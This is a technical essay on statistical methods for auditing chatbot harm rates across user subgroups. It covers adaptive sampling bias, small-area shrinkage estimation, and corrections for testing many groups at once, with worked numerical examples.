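An adaptive audit can show that an AI is failing some group of users, but the average harm rate over all labelled conversations is usually too high because the auditor deliberately looked for harm. If the groups are known, weighting each group's rate by its true share corrects for this, as in stratified sampling.

The estimated harm rate within a group can still be wrong. Suppose a group's true rate is 5%. The developer labels 20 conversations, moves on if none is harmful, and otherwise labels 20 more. The first batch has no harmful conversations 36% of the time, and the estimate then stays at zero. Over many repetitions the estimate averages 4.1%, because the developer never collects the data that would correct those zeros. Stopping as soon as harm appears makes the estimate too high on average. If the developer labels until the first harmful conversation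 and divides one by the number labelled, the estimate averages 15.8%.

The inverse weights from two-phase sampling can correct the bias from moving on too early. In the example, the developer could continue after a clean first batch with a probability of one in ten, and give the resulting second batch a weight of ten. The average of the first batch's rate and the second batch's weighted rate, counting an unsampled batch as zero, is then unbiased but noisier. Chugg and colleagues use the same kind of weight in their betting test, and the auditor can change the sampling probabilities over time if they set them before seeing each result. Their bound on the time to detection grows with the square of the largest weight, so detection can take much longer when some conversations are rarely sampled.

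*CELEUS* (2026) combines targeted selection with e-processes. It uses scores predicted before the evaluation to help choose informative test cases. Its confidence intervals for the average risk stay valid as labelling continues. A simpler option is to keep a separate random sample for estimating rates and use the adaptive sample only to search for failures.

Certification needs more care than detection when the developer chooses groups adaptively. If the developer combines safe conversations from several groups in one e-process against the hypothesis that every group's rate is at least 1%, a result of 20 shows only that some group's rate is lower. The developer could get that result by sampling mostly from safe groups. Certifying each group requires a separate e-process, and a further correction if all the certificates must hold together.

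### When the search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor labels 400 conversations, 20 from each of 20 groups, and finds no harm. Pooling them gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the average harm rate across the 20 groups. The bound for any single group is still 13.9%, and the data give no bound for groups the auditor didn't sample.

Zhou and colleagues deal with this by testing a different hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing group within a set budget of labels. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the budget runs out, because an auditor who has found nothing so far could still succeed with the remaining labels.

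Passing a weak audit is little evidence that a system has no failing group. In the first experiment, the stratified and pre-learned strategies often passed systems that had one. The adaptive auditor needed more labels to pass a system with no failing group, which Zhou and colleagues consider desirable because this auditor was better at finding weak spots. They show that passing an audit implies that no failing group exists only if the auditor would eventually find any such group, and only as the budget grows without limit.

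A search can sometimes support the more modest claim that it was reasonable to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) considers a company that trains many models to find one that discriminates less. The paper's method bounds how much the company could gain by training more models, so the company can show a court that it searched reasonably. A similar result for a chatbot could justify ending a particular search, but it would not bound the harm rate for a group the search could not reach.

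A developer can also test the auditor by planting failures in groups of the relevant size and counting how many the auditor finds. If the auditor finds all 59 independently planted failures, the upper bound on its miss rate is 5%. This bound applies only to failures like the planted ones. A group that received few labels remains largely untested, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating such a scenario as verified safe.

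## Estimating small subgroups by borrowing data from others

A *direct estimate* of a subgroup's harm rate uses only that subgroup's own labelled data. The estimate is very noisy when the subgroup has few labelled conversations, and a developer may get a less noisy one by also using data from other groups. Government statisticians have done this for decades. They call it *small-area estimation*, where an "area" can be a county, a school district or a demographic group.

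### Incomes in small towns

National surveys have the same difficulty as a random sample of conversations. A survey large enough to measure income in a whole state may reach only a few households in any one county. Demand for local figures has still grown, as Datta and Ghosh (2012) explain in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*. In the early 1990s, for example, the US Congress required the Secretary of Commerce to publish poverty estimates for states, counties and school districts at least every two years.

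The best-known method dates from 1979, when Robert Fay and Roger Herriot estimated income per person in American places with fewer than 1,000 residents. They had a noisy census sample for each place, plus information that did not depend on it, including tax returns, housing data and the average income of the surrounding county. They used a regression to predict each place's income from the additional information, then took a weighted average of the prediction and the sample figure. The results had smaller errors on average than either the sample figures or the county averages, and the Census Bureau adopted the method.

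### The Fay–Herriot model

Applied to harm rates, the model makes two assumptions about each group:

direct estimate: y = θ + e, where e has mean 0 and variance d

true rate: θ = m + v, where v has mean 0 and variance σ²

Here θ is the group's true harm rate and y is the rate in its labelled sample. The sampling error e has variance d, which shrinks as the developer labels more of the group's conversations. The regression's prediction for the group, m, can depend on anything the developer knows about every group, such as its language, its mix of topics, or how often an automated judge flags its conversations. The last term, v, is the difference between the group's true rate and m, and σ is the typical size of such differences. The model treats e and v as normally distributed.

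The best estimate of θ under these assumptions is

γ × y + (1 − γ) × m, with γ = σ²/(σ² + d).

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. In a large group, d is small, so γ is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the group's own data. In a small group, d is large, so the estimate moves most of the way to the prediction. Statisticians call this movement *shrinkage*.

Suppose a developer has labelled 30 conversations from a group and found three harmful ones, so y is 10%. The regression predicts 2%, and true rates typically differ from their predictions by 2 percentage points. Then

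d = 0.1 × 0.9 / 30 = 0.003

σ² = 0.02² = 0.0004

γ = 0.0004 / 0.0034 = 0.118

and the estimate is 0.118 × 10% + 0.882 × 2%, or about 2.9%.

Lowering an estimate from 10% to 2.9% is a large change, but it can be reasonable because small samples produce alarming figures by chance. If 50 groups all had a true rate of 2% and the developer labelled 30 conversations from each, there would be a 67% chance that at least one group had three or more harmful conversations, a direct estimate of at least 10%. A developer who took the direct estimates at face value would greatly overstate the differences between groups.

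Smoothed estimates, by contrast, understate how much the groups differ. In this example, the true rates have a spread of 2 points, while the direct estimates have a spread of 5.8 points and the smoothed estimates only 0.7. *Correcting the bias in the range of a statistic across small areas* warns of both errors and recommends constrained Bayesian methods, which shrink the estimates less so that their spread is correct. Without this correction, a list of smoothed harm rates will make the groups look more equal than they are.

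### Why rare harms need a different model

The variance of the smoothed estimate is γ × d, which gives a 95% interval from −0.7% to 6.6% in the example. The interval is flawed because it includes impossible negative harm rates and excludes the 10% rate that the developer observed.

Both problems come from using a normal model for a count of rare events. The developer has to calculate d from the sample, and the three harmful conversations make the sample look noisy. If the true rate were 2%, as the regression predicts, d would be 0.00065 instead of 0.003, and the estimate would be 5.0% instead of 2.9%. So the more harm the sample contains, the less weight the group's own data receive. If the sample contains no harmful conversations, the calculated d is zero, γ is 1, and the estimated harm rate is exactly 0% with no uncertainty.

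Datta and Ghosh note that analysts usually treat the sampling variances as known, although they actually use smoothed estimates. Smoothing helps, but modelling the count itself is more natural. In a *beta-binomial model*, the number of harmful conversations follows a binomial distribution, and the groups' true rates follow a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with a mean of 2% and a spread of 2 points has the same effect as adding 48 imaginary conversations to the sample, of which 0.96 are harmful. The estimate becomes (3 + 0.96) / (30 + 48), or 5.1%.

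| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with a Clopper–Pearson interval | 10% | 2.1% to 26.5% |
| Fay–Herriot | 2.9% | −0.7% to 6.6% |
| Beta-binomial | 5.1% | 1.4% to 10.9% |

The two models start from the same prediction and the same spread, and they still differ by more than two points.

Another option is to keep the normal distribution but apply it to the logit of the harm rate, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which can take any value while θ stays between 0 and 1. Lei and Si (2025) use this model in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*. Predictors are easy to add because the model is an ordinary logistic regression with an extra term for each group.

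### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Pollsters often combine such a regression with a correction for unrepresentative samples. They divide the population into cells, such as women aged 35 to 64 in one postcode, and fit a multilevel regression, which estimates the rate in every cell and shrinks the cells with little data. Then they *poststratify*, which means weighting each cell by its true size. If N is the number of people in a cell and π its estimated rate, the estimate for an area is

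sum of (N × π) / sum of N, over all the cells in the area.

Suppose a fifth of Burmese conversations are about health, and the estimated harm rate is 3% for those and 0.5% for the rest. The group's estimated harm rate is then 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 1%. If half of the labelled conversations were about health, an unweighted average over them would give 1.75%.

Lei and Si applied the method to coronavirus tests from a hospital system in the American Midwest. The patients did not represent the local population, so they formed cells by sex, age, race and postcode and took the cell sizes from census data. A chatbot developer could count conversations by language or topic in the same way. But the developer has no such count for people in a crisis, only the output of a classifier that makes mistakes. Poststratification also requires the labelled conversations in each cell to resemble the unlabelled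 ones, so it can't correct a sample made up of complaints.

### Tests on AI systems

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to AI audits in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. One of their datasets contained hospital records of patients with diabetes, and a model predicted which of them would be readmitted. They drew evaluation samples of 5,000 patients and divided each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

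Their regression has a term for each race, age band and gender, plus one for each of the 32 combinations, and a penalty that shrinks the terms toward zero. It reproduces the direct estimates with no penalty and gives every group the same value with a very large one. The researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, testing each setting on data left out of the fit. In groups of 25 or fewer, its errors were much smaller than those of the direct estimates. Simpler shrinkage formulas did about as well, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

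The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the direct ones and still contained the true values about as often as they should. Labelling 56% more patients would be expected to narrow the direct intervals by the same 20%. An older Bayesian method gave even narrower intervals, but they contained the true values too rarely. No method helped enough for some measures, such as the share of high-risk patients that the model missed. The intervals for that share were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive and caution against reading it as evidence that the groups fared equally.

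More recently, Kawano and colleagues tested the Fay–Herriot model and several extensions on two datasets in which every outcome was known, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. The first dataset had 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types, and they aimed to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on each type. They repeatedly sampled 10% of the questions, or about 27 per type. They also had three sources of outside information: the answers of a small model specialized in mathematics, the answers of a small general model, and the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

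The table gives the typical error for a task type, in percentage points of accuracy, as they added one component at a time.

| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Past difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Shrinkage toward a common average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| The same, after correcting each direct estimate with the outside information | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
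| Shrinkage toward a prediction for each type | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, with related types sharing more | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The correction in the third row is a tuned form of prediction-powered inference. Shrinkage alone reduced the error by only 2%, because the task types differed too much for their average to be a useful guide. Most of the improvement came from the outside information, especially when it predicted how each type would differ from the others. Even the best combination reduced the error slightly less than doubling the number of labels, which cut the error of the direct estimate to 5.6 points.

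A predictor that is accurate for individual cases isn't always the most useful for groups. The two small models' answers predicted about equally well whether phi-4 would get a particular question right. But the general model's average scores better predicted which task types phi-4 would do badly on, so using that model reduced the error more. A developer who plans to use an automated judge this way should check how well the judge predicts differences between groups, not only how often it agrees with people about single conversations.

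The second dataset was PRISM again, with 68,371 responses rated from 1 to 100. The researchers formed 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 language models and three conversation types, and this time sampled at random within each group. They used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to predict every rating, for about six dollars in total. Its predictions correlated only moderately with individual ratings (0.40) but strongly with group averages (0.93).

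With about 108 labels per group, the typical error was 2.5 points for the direct estimates and 1.5 for the best smoothed ones. Doubling the labels would have reduced the direct error only to 1.7. In the quarter of groups with the least precise data, the 95% intervals for the direct estimates averaged 15 points in one sample. Correcting the estimates with the outside information reduced this average to 12, and smoothing them as well reduced it to 7.

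This success depended partly on information that a chatbot developer may not have. The best method used the judge's predictions and details of each response, including whether the participant had preferred it to the others. Preferred responses had much higher ratings, so knowing the preference is close to knowing the rating. With the judge's predictions alone, the lowest error was 1.9 points.

Neither dataset tests the method on rare harm. Accuracy and satisfaction vary a great deal within every group, so even a small sample is informative. When a task type's sampled answers were all right or all wrong, the calculated variance was zero and the researchers excluded that type from the results. This affected fewer than one of the 34 types on average. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 97% of groups with 30 labelled conversations would have no harm in their sample, and the same rule would exclude them.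 Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be especially valuable for monitoring rare outcomes, but they did not test this.

### The group that differs

Shrinkage works well when groups resemble their predictions. A safety audit is largely a search for groups that don't.

In theory, shrinkage lowers the expected total error across groups, but the error for an individual group can still rise sharply. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that, when estimating three or more averages, shrinking them all gives a lower expected sum of squared errors than leaving them alone. Datta and Ghosh trace the modern idea of shrinkage to this result.

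In the Fay–Herriot model, the smoothed estimate has a lower expected squared error than the direct one only if the group's true rate is within √(d + 2σ²) of its prediction. With the values in the example, that limit is 6.2 percentage points, so smoothing reduces the expected squared error for a group with a true rate of 5% and increases it for one with a true rate of 10%.

The model's intervals become unreliable even sooner. The next table changes only the group's true rate, keeping the prediction at 2% and the variances the same.

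| True harm rate | Average smoothed estimate | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | more than 99% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 95% |
| 6% | 2.5% | 59% |
| 7% | 2.6% | 13% |
| 10% | 2.9% | almost zero |

If the model is right about the spread, only about 2% of groups have true rates above 6%. The intervals therefore contain the true rate for 95% of groups, and they miss mainly for groups whose true rates are furthest from their predictions. Lei and Si describe the same pattern in Bayesian intervals generally, which can be right on average across groups but unreliable for a particular group.

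In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) simulated school test results in American states and estimated the average score of small racial groups in each state. Their standard pooled model lets states differ in their overall level but assumes that a student's background has the same effect everywhere. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in ten states that were similar to the rest of the country, and 50% of the time in ten that were not. For Asian students in Alaska the figure was 2%, and for American Indian students in South Carolina it was zero. The simulated scores had the kind of structure that the standard model assumes, which should have favoured it.

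A chatbot developer could easily make a similar assumption, such as that a crisis raises the harm rate by the same factor in every language. If the chatbot handles crises badly only in Burmese, the estimate for Burmese speakers in crisis will then come mostly from English conversations in which the chatbot did well.

Suppose the developer in the running example has studied other groups and found an average rate of 0.1% with a spread of 0.1 percentage points. A beta-binomial model then adds 998 imaginary conversations to the subgroup's data, about one of them harmful. If the developer labels 299 of the subgroup's conversations and finds 15 harmful ones, the direct estimate is 5%, which matches the true rate and is strong evidence of a failure. The model reduces that estimate by about three quarters, to 1.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.9%.

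The estimate depends heavily on the assumed spread. Suppose 99 groups have a rate of 0.1% and one has a rate of 5%, and the developer knows this when choosing the spread. The average rate is then 0.15% and the spread is 0.49 points. The beta-binomial estimate rises to 4.2%, but the Fay–Herriot estimate is still only 0.8%. In practice, the developer has to estimate the spread from noisy data, and a single unusual group may add very little to that estimate.

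### Replies to the objection

One reply is to use better predictors. If the regression includes variables that capture what makes a group different, it will predict a high harm rate for a failing group, and shrinkage will do little damage. Kawano and colleagues' results support this, since good predictors accounted for most of their improvement. But the predictors have to detect the failure in question. If an automated judge misses bad crisis advice in Burmese, it will predict a low harm rate for that group, and shrinkage will pull the estimate from human labels toward that mistaken prediction.

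Another approach is to use the data to determine how much to borrow. Yavuz and Kaplan's model gave each background variable its own spread between states, so it borrowed heavily where states were alike and little where they differed. Its intervals contained the true average 93% of the time in both sets of states. But in the similar states, its typical error was about twice that of the standard model (10.8 points against 5.2), mostly because of groups with three or fewer students. A further check found no gain in precision over direct estimates in the simulation.

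The flexible model did better on real data. Yavuz and Kaplan used international test results from 78 countries to estimate average mathematics scores for native students and two groups of immigrants. For groups of up to 30 students, the average interval was 109 points wide with direct estimation and 79 with the flexible model. The standard model's intervals were about 6 points wide, even though some groups had only a handful of students. The researchers acknowledge that the flexible model's narrower intervals could reflect its assumptions as well as real information, because the true averages are unknown.

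A developer can also require intervals that hold for every group separately. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The intervals that Lei and Si study divide the 5% unevenly to make the interval as short as possible when the model's prediction is about right. The total stays at 5% for every possible true rate, so a bad prediction should widen the interval without making it unreliable. This guarantee is exact for normally distributed data but only approximate for proportions. In simulations based on the coronavirus tests, intervals from the better versions usually contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they fell short of that in two postcodes.

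Their results for counties with very few positive tests are the closest available comparison for rare harms. The table shows the calibrated intervals, which Lei and Si recommend for rates near zero.

| County | Tests | Observed rate | Pooled Bayesian interval | Wilson interval | Calibrated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 0% | 0.8% to 1.8% | 0% to 6.5% | 0% to 6.5% |
| 30 | 81 | 0% | 0.9% to 2.1% | 0% to 4.5% | 0% to 4.5% |
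| 54 | 1,027 | 0.2% | 0.9% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 0.8% | 0% to 0.9% |

The pooled intervals are much narrower in the first two counties, but in county 54 the pooled interval excludes the observed rate despite more than 1,000 tests. The calibrated intervals avoid that mistake, but they are no narrower than the Wilson intervals, which use no data from other counties. If these were harm rates and the limit were 2%, the pooled interval would be enough to certify county 20 after 55 clean tests, while the calibrated interval would extend far above the limit.

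Validation on held-out data is a further safeguard. Kawano and colleagues divide the labelled sample into five parts, fit each method on four of them, and compare its estimates with direct estimates from the fifth. Because those direct estimates are noisy, an uncorrected comparison exaggerates the method's error, by a factor of four in their tests. Their correction brought the reported error to within about 7% of the true error. In a demonstration on a single sample, the corrected errors ranked all seven candidate methods in the right order.

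However, that score is an average over groups. The PRISM study weighted each group by its traffic, so a group with a 0.1% share would have almost no influence on which method scores best. The developer could calculate the score for the small group alone, but if the group has 30 labelled conversations, each held-out part contains only six. At a harm rate of 5%, there is a 74% chance that none of the six contains harm. Validation therefore has little power to show that a method works for a particular small group, even when it can show that the method works for most groups.

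### Whether a smoothed estimate can certify a group

Suppose again that 99 of 100 groups are safe. A developer could certify all 100 without reading any conversations, and 99 of the certificates would be correct. Using a model that treats the groups as interchangeable can lead to much the same result. In the running example, with a spread of 0.1 points, the model's upper bound for the subgroup is 0.3% before any of its conversations are labelled, so the subgroup would already pass a limit of 1%. The error rate over all groups would be acceptable, but the one unsafe group, with a harm rate of 5%, would be certified as safe.

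If the upper bound must instead hold 95% of the time whatever the group's true rate, data from other groups can't make it appreciably tighter than the Clopper–Pearson bound from the group's own conversations. The calibrated intervals get shorter by moving the risk of error from one end to the other, but a one-sided upper bound already has all its risk at one end. Certifying a limit of 1% therefore still takes 299 clean conversations from the group.

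A developer could argue that the other groups are informative, for example because two dialects are so close that the chatbot treats them identically. That may be true, but the certificate then depends on this argument as much as on the data, so an outsider needs to be able to examine the argument.

Smoothed estimates are more useful for describing how a service performs across many ordinary groups, where readers want a smaller average error, than for deciding which group to label next. A pooled model might give a barely tested group a narrow interval around the average, leading the developer to label other groups instead.

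Withholding figures for small groups avoids misleading estimates but can leave large gaps in the published results. The main American school assessment publishes no average for groups of fewer than 62 students. Yavuz and Kaplan report that, in some years, this left American Indian and Alaska Native students without a published result in more than 40 states.

Publishing the direct estimate beside the smoothed one is better than publishing only the smoothed one or nothing. For the group with three harmful conversations in 30, a developer would give the counts, the direct estimate of 10% with its interval from 2.1% to 26.5%, the prediction of 2%, and the beta-binomial estimate of 5.1%. Readers could then see how much the data from other groups lowers the estimate, and that the group needs more data of its own. Another 100 of its conversations would usually show whether its rate is nearer 10%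 or 2%, since the developer would expect about ten harmful ones at 10% and two at 2%.

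## Testing many subgroups at once

A developer will usually want to check dozens or hundreds of subgroups, and each test adds another chance of error. If each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm about a safe group, a developer testing 100 safe groups should expect about five false alarms. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), guidance from the European medicines regulator, gives an example in which only five independent subgroup tests at the 2.5% level have a 12% chance of producing at least one false positive.

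### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

The same thing happens when a developer ranks the groups without running any tests. Suppose 100 groups all have a true harm rate of 2%, and the developer labels 100 conversations from each. There is a 79% chance that at least one group will have an observed rate of 6% or more, and the highest observed rate will average 6.2%. About 13 groups will show no harm. The developer could truthfully report that observed harm rates ranged from 0% to 6%, even though the true rates are identical.

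Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this affects many common measures of disparity, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the average distance from the mean. For the variance between groups, they give an exact formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In the example, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.02 × 0.98 / 100, so the observed rates will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, every measure of the differences between groups was too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer who compares 40 languages and 15 age bands could therefore conclude that language matters more than age, even if the true differences are the same size.

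The formula also suggests subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance as a remedy. Bootstrapped confidence intervals need a further correction, because bootstrapping (drawing new samples from the data and repeating the calculation on each) adds a second layer of noise about as large as the first. When all groups performed equally in the simulations, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero. After a correction for both layers of noise, the intervals contained the true variance at least 93% of the time.

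Lum and colleagues then tested a model that predicts which people in a US census dataset have high incomes. The uncorrected intervals suggested that the model was better at recognizing high earners in some racial and age groups than in others. The corrected intervals included zero, but some groups were tiny, so this doesn't prove that the model worked equally well for all of them. A corrected variance also can't identify which group the model is failing. Shrinkage pulls the worst group's figure back toward the others, even when the model really does perform badly for that group.

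### Which claims need a correction

How much a developer has to correct for the number of groups depends on what they want to claim.

| Claim about a 1% limit | Correction | Conversations per group, if none is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| One group, chosen in advance, is below the limit | None | 299 |
| All 100 groups are below the limit | None, if every group has to pass | 299 |
| Every group on a list of those that passed is below the limit | Bonferroni | 757 |

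The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 100 groups, each may have only a 0.05% chance of passing wrongly, so the chance that any does is at most 5%. The zero-failure formula then gives ln 0.0005 / ln 0.99, or 757 conversations per group. The resulting upper bounds are simultaneous, meaning all 100 hold together with 95% confidence. The number per group grows slowly, by about 229 conversations for every tenfold increase in the number of groups. The total grows much faster and is 75,700 for 100 groups.

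The claim that all the groups are below the limit needs no correction for the number of groups tested. If the claim is false, at least one group has a harm rate of 1% or more. The developer could still make the claim only if that group passed its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding more groups can only make this less likely, since they must all pass too. Statisticians call this the *intersection-union* argument. EMEA accepts the same reasoning for drug trials that must succeed on several outcomes, because the investigator can't pick the most favourable result.

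Requiring every group to pass reduces power. Suppose every group has a true harm rate of 0.1%. Each group then has a 74% chance of producing 299 conversations with no harm, but the chance that all 100 groups do so is about one in ten trillion. If the developer instead labels 913 conversations per group and allows up to four harmful ones, each group passes 99.75% of the time and all of them pass 78% of the time. The single claim can therefore require more data per group than the Bonferroni figure of 757 conversations suggests.

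The argument also fails if the developer changes the claim after testing, for example by publishing a certificate for each of 93 groups that passed. If all 100 groups had a harm rate of exactly 1%, about five would pass a 299-conversation test by chance, and all five certificates would be wrong. Certifying each passing group separately therefore requires the Bonferroni correction.

Each group's test can't be looser than the 5% level, even when every group must pass. If one group is at the limit and the other 99 are almost perfectly safe, the chance of a false claim is close to 5%, and a single failing group is the case that matters most here. Requiring every group to pass adds protection only when several groups are bad. For example, two independent groups that are both at the limit have only a 0.25% chance of both passing.

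Another option is to test the groups in an order fixed in advance, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. EMEA allows this for outcomes ranked by importance. A developer might start with people in crisis, then teenagers, then speakers of each language. This method needs no correction for multiple tests, but if the test for teenagers fails, the developer can't certify safety for any of the language groups, however good their results.

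The intersection-union test also gives only a yes-or-no result. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) compares it with a method that also provides simultaneous confidence intervals. That method has less power, but according to the paper, the loss is acceptable in some settings, depending on the number of tests and how strongly they are correlated.

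### Groups defined by several traits

A system can treat every broad group equally and still fail people who belong to two of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical population divided evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each racial group, but rejects every black woman and every white man.

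Checking every combination of traits is difficult because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations. If users were spread evenly across them, each combination would contain about 0.1% of users, like the subgroup in the running example. Certifying every combination separately at 1% would take at least 988 labeled conversations from each, or about a million in total. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups in a European example with six traits, including ethnic background (nine categories) and nationality (twelve), before adding age.

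Kearns and colleagues show that, under their criterion, computation is a bigger obstacle than sample size. For d yes-or-no traits, estimating an average for each of the 2^d groups to within an error of ε takes a sample roughly proportional to d/ε², so doubling the number of traits only doubles the data needed. A computer can easily check 2,592 groups one by one, but not the million billion groups that 50 traits would produce. The researchers also prove that finding the failing group is as hard as a well-known machine learning problem that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can solve in every case. But ordinary methods often do well on real data, so an auditor can train a model to predict from people's traits how the system will treat them, and then examine the groups it picks out.

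Their criterion multiplies a group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and requires the result to stay below a threshold. This makes the estimates stable but protects small groups very little. With a threshold of 0.1 percentage points, the subgroup in the running example would pass even if all its conversations were harmful.

Himmelreich and colleagues object that such a criterion lowers the standard for the very groups that most need protection. It also discourages developers from collecting data. If a model is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall, increasing the group's share of the dataset from 1% to 20% raises its unfairness score from 0.007 to 0.14, although the model is no less accurate for the group. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.014, an arithmetic slip.) Kearns and colleagues can reasonably reply that no audit can measure performance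 in arbitrarily small groups, but an auditor could instead report that a group is too small to judge.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose an alternative that sets one minimum standard for every group. Their "optimist" presumes that all groups meet it until the data prove otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes that at least one group does not. Collecting little data makes the optimist's test easy to pass. The pessimist's test is an intersection-union test, so it needs no correction for the number of groups. As written, though, it uses the normal approximation, so an exact bound would be safer for small groups.

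### Bootstrap bounds for overlapping groups

Groups defined by combined traits often overlap. Burmese-speaking teenagers are also Burmese speakers, so if chance makes the observed harm rate too low in one group, it will probably do the same in the other. The Bonferroni correction remains valid for overlapping groups, but it ignores these correlations and so can require more data than necessary. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for the correlations by bootstrapping all the groups together. A developer could use this approach to get upper bounds on harm rates.

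1. Label a random sample of n conversations and calculate each group's harm rate.
2. Draw n conversations from this sample with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and calculate the rates again.
3. For each group, calculate how far the new rate falls below the original one, multiply this by a factor that depends on the group's size, and keep only the largest result across all groups.
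4. Repeat the second and third steps several hundred times, and find the value t that 95% of these largest results do not exceed.
5. Add a margin to each group's original rate, using t and the group's size.

Because t comes from the largest shortfall across all groups, the bounds hold for all of them at once. Adding a group that almost duplicates another hardly changes t, whereas under Bonferroni it counts as a separate test.

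The factor in the third step is necessary because rates in tiny groups fluctuate so much that they would otherwise determine t for everyone. In the recommended version, the margin is

t × (standard deviation of all scores) × max(share, p*)^1.5 / share².

Here p* is a minimum share that the auditor chooses, 1% in the paper's examples. For groups above this minimum, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's sample size, as usual. For smaller groups, it widens much faster. At a share of 0.1%, it is about 32 times as wide as the usual scaling would make it, so the bound would probably be useless for the subgroup in the running example.

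The auditor could choose a smaller p*, but the guarantee holds only in large samples. In one simulation, bounds that should have held simultaneously 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 observations and 88% with 1,600. The problem is worse when harms are rare. If a group's sample contains no harmful conversations, its resamples won't either, so resampling can't show how high that group's rate might be. Exact bounds with a Bonferroni correction are safer for small groups and rare harms.

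### Flagging groups for follow-up

A developer who only wants to choose groups for closer examination can tolerate a few false alarms if most alarms are real. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The developer ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, here the probability of at least as many harmful conversations as were observed if the group's harm rate were exactly 1%. With 100 groups and a false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.001 for the smallest p-value, 0.002 for the next, and so on up to 0.1. The developer flags the last group in the ranking whose p-value is within its threshold, along with every group ranked before it.

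The following invented results come from 100 groups with 100 labelled conversations each.

| Harmful conversations | Groups | p-value | Thresholds | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.00007 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0034 | 0.003 and 0.004 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.005 to 0.007 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 0.079 | 0.008 to 0.012 | No |
| 2 or fewer | 88 | 0.26 or more | 0.013 to 0.1 | No |

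The third p-value is slightly above its threshold, but the developer flags both the third and fourth groups because the fourth p-value is within its threshold. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would flag only the two groups with the smallest p-values. An uncorrected test at the 5% level would flag seven.

Cherian and Candès recommend this procedure for flagging groups and simultaneous bounds for certifying them, because falsely certifying a group usually does more damage than falsely flagging one. They prove that the procedure works in large samples for overlapping groups when each result is a yes or no and the target is known in advance. They tried it on COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. The audit looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which COMPAS wrongly rated people high-risk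 at least five percentage points more often than average. It flagged nearly every group of people under 25.

### Whether to limit false alarms at all

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure helps least when only one group is failing. If no other group stands out, the failing group has to meet the strictest threshold, which is the same as Bonferroni's. With 100 labelled conversations from the subgroup in the running example, the developer would need to find six harmful ones and would have only a 38% chance of doing so. An uncorrected 5% test requires four and would detect the failure 74% of the time.

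An even looser rule could be better. Suppose the other 99 groups have a harm rate of 0.1%, and the developer follows up on any group with two or more harmful conversations. This rule would catch the failing subgroup 96% of the time and produce fewer than one false alarm on average. Following up on a false alarm might take a few hundred labels. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, missing the subgroup for two weeks would mean about 70,000 more harmful conversations.

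EMEA reached a similar conclusion about drugs, calling corrections counterproductive when many tests are used to flag potential risks. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, repeats this advice and adds that failing to prove harm does not prove that a drug is harmless. But a developer should limit how many alarms it accepts, because following them up means people read more private conversations, and reviewers may stop taking alarms seriously if most are false. Lum and colleagues also warn that fixing a disparity that doesn't exist can make a model worse for everyone. A loose rule is therefore suitable for deciding where to look, but a public statement that a system is failing a group needs stronger evidence.

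Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop a strict test for formally declaring a violation and separate tests for screening. In both cases, the auditor chooses a tolerance in advance and tests whether a group's disparity exceeds it. The strict test compares how well the best explanation within the tolerance fits the data with how well the best explanation overall fits. It limits false declarations to 5% even when the true disparity is exactly at the tolerance. The screening tests miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms.

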